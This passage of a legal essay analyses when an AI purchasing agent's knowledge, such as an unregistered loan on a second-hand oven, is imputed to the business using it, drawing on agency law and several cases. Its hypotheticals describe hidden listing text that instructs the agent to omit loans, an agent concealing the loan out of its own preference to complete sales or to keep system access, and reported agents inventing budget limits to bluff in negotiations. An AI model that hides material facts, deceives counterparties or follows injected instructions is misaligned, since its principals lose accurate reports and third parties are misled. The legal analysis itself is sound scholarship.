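Knowledge may matter more under California law. In 2004 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, argued that Gmail violated a state statute against "reading or attempting to read or learning the contents or meaning" of messages. Whether Google "learned" what an email meant is close to the question Chopra and White ask. Koh found that the statute covered email and that Google was not exempt as a public utility, and she allowed a claim under it to proceed.

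Knowledge matters even less under EU privacy law. Chopra concedes that this law applies to the "mere processing" of personal data, so a company cannot avoid it by showing that its software understood nothing. Imputation is more useful under rules that depend on what a person knew, such as those that protect innocent buyers.

### An AI purchasing agent and an undisclosed loan

*The Coasean Singularity* (Shahidi, Rusak et al., 2025) examines AI agents that search, negotiate and buy on behalf of human principals. Suppose a bakery uses one to buy a second-hand oven from a restaurant. The restaurant uploads several documents, including a loan agreement that gives a finance company a security interest in the oven, which is a right to take the oven if the restaurant fails to repay. The finance company never registered this interest. The AI agent reads the agreement, but its summary for the bakery's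 manager covers only the price, condition and delivery date. The manager approves the purchase, and the agent completes it. The restaurant then defaults, and the finance company claims the oven.

This example assumes that the bakery can keep the oven only if it had no notice of the security interest, and that the AI agent is the bakery's legal agent, as Chopra and White propose. The Uniform Commercial Code, which governs most American sales of goods, has its own rules on when an organisation has notice. The results below come from applying sections 5.03 and 5.04, not from court holdings.

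In the basic case the bakery loses. The agreement was genuine and in the agent's working context, so the agent knew about the security interest. That fact was material to its duties, because a buyer's agent should consider whether anyone else can take the goods. The agent owed nobody a duty of confidentiality and was not disloyal; it wrote a poor summary. The bakery therefore has notice even though no employee had heard of the loan. The bakery's best argument would concern the scope of the agent's task. If it had asked the agent only to compare prices and left the purchase to an employee, the loan might not have been material to the agent's duties.

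**The agent learned the fact while serving another customer.** Suppose a software vendor runs the same AI agent for many businesses, and the agent read the loan agreement while helping a caterer who was considering the oven. Stocker and Lehr note that it may be unclear who an AI agent's principal is, but in this example the agent served the caterer first and the bakery later. If the vendor keeps its customers' data separate, the agent could not access the agreement when it worked for the bakery, so there is no knowledge to impute.

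If the agent's memory carries over between customers, most American courts would impute the fact to the bakery, though courts in Alabama and Minnesota might not. The fact would also not be imputed if the agent had to keep the caterer's documents confidential. But this exception, in section 5.03, depends on a duty that the agent owes, and a program that is not a legal person cannot owe one. To apply the exception, a court would have to treat the vendor's promise of confidentiality as the agent's duty. That extension would be sensible, but the need for it is a difficulty for the view that a program can be a legal agent without being a legal person.

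Suppose the agent read the agreement in March, the bakery's system routinely erased its records in April, and the agent bought the oven in June. If the agent could no longer access a copy, it no longer knew about the loan, much like a human agent who has forgotten a fact, so the bakery probably has no notice.

A court would rely less on presumptions about memory than it would with a human agent, because system logs might show exactly what the software could still access. The logs might also count against the bakery, since a surviving entry that read "loan agreement, oven" could still have given the agent reason to know. If a manager ordered the deletion because of what the agreement said, the manager's knowledge would be enough for a court to impute that knowledge to the bakery.

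**The seller manipulated the agent.** Suppose the restaurant hid text in its listing that told purchasing software to omit loans from its summaries. This resembles Henry's bribe to Bernard, so on DeMott's analysis the bakery would not have notice. A court that required complete disloyalty might disagree. The finance company, like Maisie, had no dealings with the buyer and could not rely on the protection for third parties.

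But the comparison with bribery may be wrong, because Bernard knew he was betraying Isabella, whereas the AI agent may have mistaken the restaurant's text for the bakery's instructions. An agent that has been tricked is not disloyal, and section 5.04 makes no exception for it. On this reading the bakery has notice, which is harsh, although it did choose software that a stranger could instruct. If the bakery then sued the restaurant for fraud, the restaurant should not be able to argue in its defense that the bakery's agent knew, because the restaurant had arranged the agent's silence.

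Suppose nobody interfered, but the agent had developed its own preference for completing purchases and concealed the loan because it might have stopped the sale. Bernard did much the same when he kept quiet to protect his commission. The agent's motives were at least mixed, so the bakery has notice.

The bakery would have a better argument if the agent's goal had nothing to do with the bakery's business. Suppose the goal was to keep its access to the restaurant's computer system, which it expected to lose if the sale fell through. The bakery could say that the agent was acting for its own purposes. The finance company could hardly reply that software has no purposes, because it would already have argued from the agent's abilities and behaviour that the agent has knowledge. Chopra and White's approach would therefore give companies a possible defence as well as a new source of liability.

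That defence would rarely succeed, because even this agent did not act solely for itself. It also got the bakery the oven it wanted. Even if the exception applied, the bakery could lose its protection by keeping the oven after learning what the agent had done.

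## Whether software fits the doctrine, and other routes to the company's knowledge

Under the Restatement, a purchasing program cannot be the bakery's legal agent, because a program neither consents to act nor owes anyone loyalty. The bakery example assumed otherwise. The comments to section 1.04 add that an agent must be a person, able to be "the holder of legal rights and the object of legal duties", which excludes animals and inanimate objects. In another comment's example, a child buys things using internet access that a parent provided. The child can bind the parent, but the computer is not the parent's agent "because it is not a person".

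### The dog that buys beer

The Restatement also explains how someone can act through a thing that is not a legal agent. If a man trains his dog to fetch beer from the local shop and pays for it later, the dog's purchases bind him. The dog is his instrumentality, meaning that he buys the beer himself through the dog. Seng and Tan (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence and Agents*, argue that the law should treat software the same way, because programs cannot be legal agents and do not need to be.

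Chopra and White relied on the rule that a child can bind a parent to a contract even though she lacks the capacity to bind herself. Seng and Tan reply that the child must still understand enough to consent to the agency, and that a program does not consent. They also find it hard to see how software could owe a duty of loyalty, or how anyone could enforce one against it. A human agent who exceeds her authority is liable to the third party for having implied that she had it. If a program did the same, the third party would have to sue its owner. If the principal owns the program, the principal would be its own agent, and if the developer owns it, the developer would become an agent in transactions it knows nothing about.

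Seng and Tan also argue that existing programs have no real autonomy and cannot handle an arbitrarily wide range of new tasks. That argument is weaker now. When Gervais and Nay obstructed their server-building agent in every way at once, it abandoned the failing tools, and in some trials it switched programming languages or wrote components by hand. But Seng and Tan's legal objection does not depend on what programs can do, since they would deny agency even to a conscious machine until the law recognised it as a person.

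Their claim that programs need not be agents is strong for contracts and accidents. In 1933 a federal appeals court held that a coin-operated gas meter could make a sale "without any working human agency". The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute for American states, covers contracts between programs, and its official comments say the necessary intention "flows from the programming and use of the machine". The drafters allowed that courts might read the Act differently if programs came to act "autonomously, and not just automatically". After an accident, an injured person can sue the company for its own carelessness in choosing, testing or monitoring the software.

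This account attributes acts to the owner, but it is much less clear that it also attributes knowledge. When the dog comes home with the beer, its owner has bought beer, but nobody would say that the owner had notice of a gas leak the dog smelled in the shop. Likewise, the bakery bought the oven through its program, but it does not follow that the bakery had notice of the loan agreement the program read. On a strict tool view, the bakery may know no more about the agreement than about a page that has passed through its photocopier.

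DeMott responded to Chopra and White's book in the 2012 online symposium. According to Chopra's summary, she disagreed about exactly how agency doctrine fitted artificial agents, but did not seem to think the attempt completely off-base and called it "lively and ingenious". Chopra replied by clarifying and defending his and White's reasons for expecting the doctrine to work. The summary does not give either argument in detail. Ian Kerr, a law professor at Ottawa, had nearly the opposite complaint, that the book relied too heavily on old legal categories when software might need new ones.

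### Which reasons for imputation still apply

For courts to extend imputation to software by analogy, the reasons behind the rule would have to apply to software too. Story's presumption that agents tell their principals what they should does not apply. A program has no duty to report, and it passes on whatever its designers and users have set it to pass on. A court can examine those settings, so it doesn't need to presume what the program passed on.

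DeMott's worry about principals who prefer not to know also applies to software. A program earns no commission, so it doesn't have that motive to keep quiet. But a company can leave creditors' claims out of the template for its program's summaries, which is easier than reaching an understanding with a human agent who may have scruples. DeMott defended a fixed rule partly because outsiders can almost never prove a tacit understanding, whereas a court can order a company to produce its template. The case for imputing knowledge to innocent companies along with guilty ones is therefore somewhat weaker for software.

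Of the rationales for imputation, risk allocation applies best to software. The company chose the software and takes the profits, and the prospect of liability gives it a reason to choose and configure the software well. The fit is still imperfect, because the bakery cannot sue its program for a loss as Isabella could sue Bernard, and the vendor's terms may rule out a claim against the vendor. A bakery that subscribes to a purchasing tool may also have no control over the tool's summaries except to buy a different one, unlike Google, which designed its own email scanner.

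None of the remaining reasons for imputing knowledge requires the agent to consent or be loyal. That is a fair argument for changing the law to cover software, but it does not show that current law already does.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit adopted the tool view of an AI agent under one statute. Perplexity makes a browser called Comet, whose optional Assistant can shop on Amazon for the user. Rijo (2026) explains in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser's display, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives navigation instructions. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon.

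Amazon had told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not welcome in its store. In November 2025 Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and in March 2026 it won a preliminary injunction. The Act punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. Judge Milan Smith wrote for the appeals panel that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so the user, not Perplexity, accessed Amazon's computers with the Assistant's help. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) notes that the panel also worried that Amazon's reading of the Act could make people criminals merely for using an AI-assisted browser.

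The panel lifted the injunction. On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, FindLaw (2026) reports. On 10 September, the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to block Perplexity and left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

The ruling is narrow. The panel said it did not establish "a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*), and it left open whether Perplexity might be liable in tort for the Assistant's actions. The result might be different for a product whose own servers contacted Amazon.

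The ruling is also about access rather than knowledge. Suppose the Assistant reads a safety warning at the bottom of a product page and the shopper never scrolls that far. Under the ruling, the shopper accessed the page, but whether she has notice of the warning is a separate question. Perplexity might also have notice because its servers received the screenshot, even though it accessed nothing under the ruling.

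Commentators on the case have also mostly discussed acts. In remarks published with McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman says the opinion invites courts to look closely at what providers do for their users, and that at some undefined point the provider becomes the actor. Internet Cases' *When the machine gets you in trouble* (2026) proposes tracing a machine's act to the person whose deliberate conduct is most closely connected with it. On this view, the software's autonomy matters less than whether its maker designed it to defeat a particular restriction. This is a sensible way to assign acts, but it works poorly for knowledge, because a person can deliberately start a program without knowing what it will find.

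### What the programmer knew

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal had to decide whose knowledge counts when software trades with software. B2C2 used a program to trade on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017 an error on Quoine's side cut the exchange off from outside price data, and most of the offers on it disappeared. The exchange's software then forced some customers who had traded with borrowed money to buy ether at whatever price was available. B2C2's program sold them 309 ether for some 3,092 bitcoin, or about 10 bitcoin each, roughly 250 times the market price of about 0.04. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

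Quoine argued that the contracts were void for mistake, a defence that depended on what B2C2 knew about the other side's error. No human at B2C2 knew of the trades as they happened. The majority therefore examined the state of mind of the B2C2 director who designed the software, from the time of programming until the trades. He had chosen the 10-bitcoin price as a fallback for when market data ran out. The majority found he did not know that anyone could accept that price only by mistake, and B2C2 won on the contract claim. The majority also held that the customers were mistaken about how the exchange would operate, not about a term of the contract.

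Jonathan Mance, dissenting, would have considered what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning the circumstances of the trades. In his view, such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong. Seng and Tan read the majority and the dissent together as accepting that traders can choose to be bound by an automated process, which again concerns acts.

Under the majority's approach, the bakery would keep its oven because neither the person who set up the purchasing agent nor the manager who approved the sale had heard of the loan. The approach suits software like B2C2's, which followed fixed rules its designer had considered in advance. It fails for an AI agent that reads documents nobody anticipated, because the company would have legal notice of almost nothing its software learned after deployment.

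Mance's approach gives a better result. A reasonable person who had seen the loan agreement would realise that a lender might claim the oven, so the bakery would have notice. This test is close to the Restatement's "reason to know", and a court could apply it without deciding that software knows anything. But the court would have to decide what the reasonable person is assumed to have seen. If the agent had skimmed ten thousand documents in a minute, a reasonable person who had studied them all would know far more than any human buyer.

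### Attributing intent to the system's user

Gervais and Nay would attribute an AI agent's conduct to its human principals without making the agent a person, and they also propose a way to attribute intent. To decide when the conduct counts as intentional, a court would weigh how autonomous the system is, how persistently it pursues a goal, whether its design induces reliance, how opaque it is, and where the company deployed it. This does not fully answer Seng and Tan's objection, because the Restatement rules that Gervais and Nay invoke apply to agents who are persons, and a court would still have to extend them to software.

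Their second experiment shows why the extension might be useful. They simulated a hundred negotiations over a software licence between pairs of AI agents, and the agents invented budget ceilings and cost constraints without being told to bluff. If a company's agent does this to a real supplier, the tool view is enough to establish that the company has made a false statement. But fraud also requires knowledge that the statement is false, as in the case of the forged Vermeer, and perhaps no employee knew. Treating the agent's deception as intentional, and attributing that intention to the company, would partly fill this gap.

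It would do little to help the finance company with a claim on the oven. The bakery's agent bought the oven on purpose, but a buyer can do that without knowing of a loan, and none of the five factors tests whether a system knew a particular fact. The closest is opacity, because Gervais and Nay would let courts draw adverse inferences against a defendant that cannot reconstruct what its system did, so a bakery that kept no logs might lose for that reason. They also suggest that deliberately declining to test an opaque system could amount to wilful blindness, which the law treats as knowledge. That would cover a bakery that had heard its tool omitted loans and chose not to check, but not one with no reason for suspicion.

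### What the company's own records contain

A company can also have notice in its own right. If the loan agreement is in the bakery's files, a court could ignore the program and consider what a reasonable person holding those files would infer. Under the Uniform Commercial Code's more specific rule, an organisation has notice once a fact reaches the individual conducting the transaction, or would have reached them if the organisation had used due diligence. Due diligence means keeping reasonable routines for passing on significant information.

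Under this rule, the purchasing agent is part of the bakery's routine. If the agent's summaries always left out claims on the goods, the routine was unreasonable and the bakery has notice. If the agent normally reported such claims but missed this one, the bakery may keep the oven. Imputation would have charged the bakery with notice in either case. This rule seems the fairest of the alternatives for a small business, though it gives the finance company less certainty and a more expensive lawsuit.

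The rule is hard to apply when software completes the purchase alone, because there is then no "individual conducting" the transaction who could learn the fact. The broader approach based on files can also miss what the agent learned, since it may have read the agreement on the restaurant's website and kept no copy. Where copies exist, a court needs some way to limit how much of a large archive the company is treated as having notice of.

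### Perrier's measure of corporate knowledge

Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, offers such a limit as a number. It measures how quickly and reliably a company could establish a fact using its people and systems. Perrier calls each available procedure a pipeline. One pipeline might search the company's files, have a language model summarise the results, and then check the summary. In simplified notation, its score is:

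score = (1 − e) / (1 + t/T)

Here t is the time or other resources the procedure is expected to take, T is a reference time chosen for the context, and e is the procedure's overall error rate. If searching, summarising and checking have error rates a, b and c, and the errors are independent, then e = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c). The company's score for a fact is that of its best pipeline, and the company counts as knowing the fact if the score reaches a threshold that depends on the legal standard and the stakes. Actual knowledge requires that the company has run the procedure, while constructive knowledge, meaning what it ought to have known, requires only that it could have.

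Suppose the bakery could search its files for claims on the oven in two seconds with a 5 per cent error rate, and the reference time is ten seconds. The score is 0.95/1.2, or about 0.79. Perrier's simulations use a threshold of 0.7, so the bakery has constructive knowledge of the loan even if nobody ran the search. With a 20 per cent error rate, the score falls to 0.67 and the bakery no longer has constructive knowledge, so worse software would protect it. Perrier would treat persistently weak systems as evidence of negligence, but the finance company needs to show notice rather than negligence.

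The choice of reference time can decide a case. Perrier simulated two invented firms searching 62 documents. On one question, the older firm's keyword search found everything relevant in 5.9 simulated seconds but scored only 0.63, so the firm did not "know" the answer. The newer firm used a language model, took about two seconds and scored 0.83. These figures imply a reference time of about ten seconds. At one minute, the keyword search would have scored 0.91. A court is very unlikely to excuse a company because an accurate search took six seconds.

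The formula also has no term for whether the proposition is true. Perrier describes a manufacturer that monitors whether a medical device fails less than 0.05 per cent of the time, and then finds a rate of 0.1 per cent. Perrier says the claim of safety now has a low score, and that the company therefore knows of a possible defect. But speed and error rate are the same whatever the monitoring finds, so the formula would still give the false claim a high score. A court would have to establish the truth separately, as Chopra and White's first condition requires.

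Another of Perrier's examples stretches the idea of an available procedure to include one the company has not built. A bank keeps an outdated system for detecting money laundering, though it has the data and staff to build a better one. Perrier suggests that a regulator could charge the bank with constructive knowledge of a scheme the better system would have caught. The bank perhaps should have known of the scheme, but it never held, in any form, the result that system would have produced. Section 5.03 would not impute notice of what someone should have known, even from a human agent.
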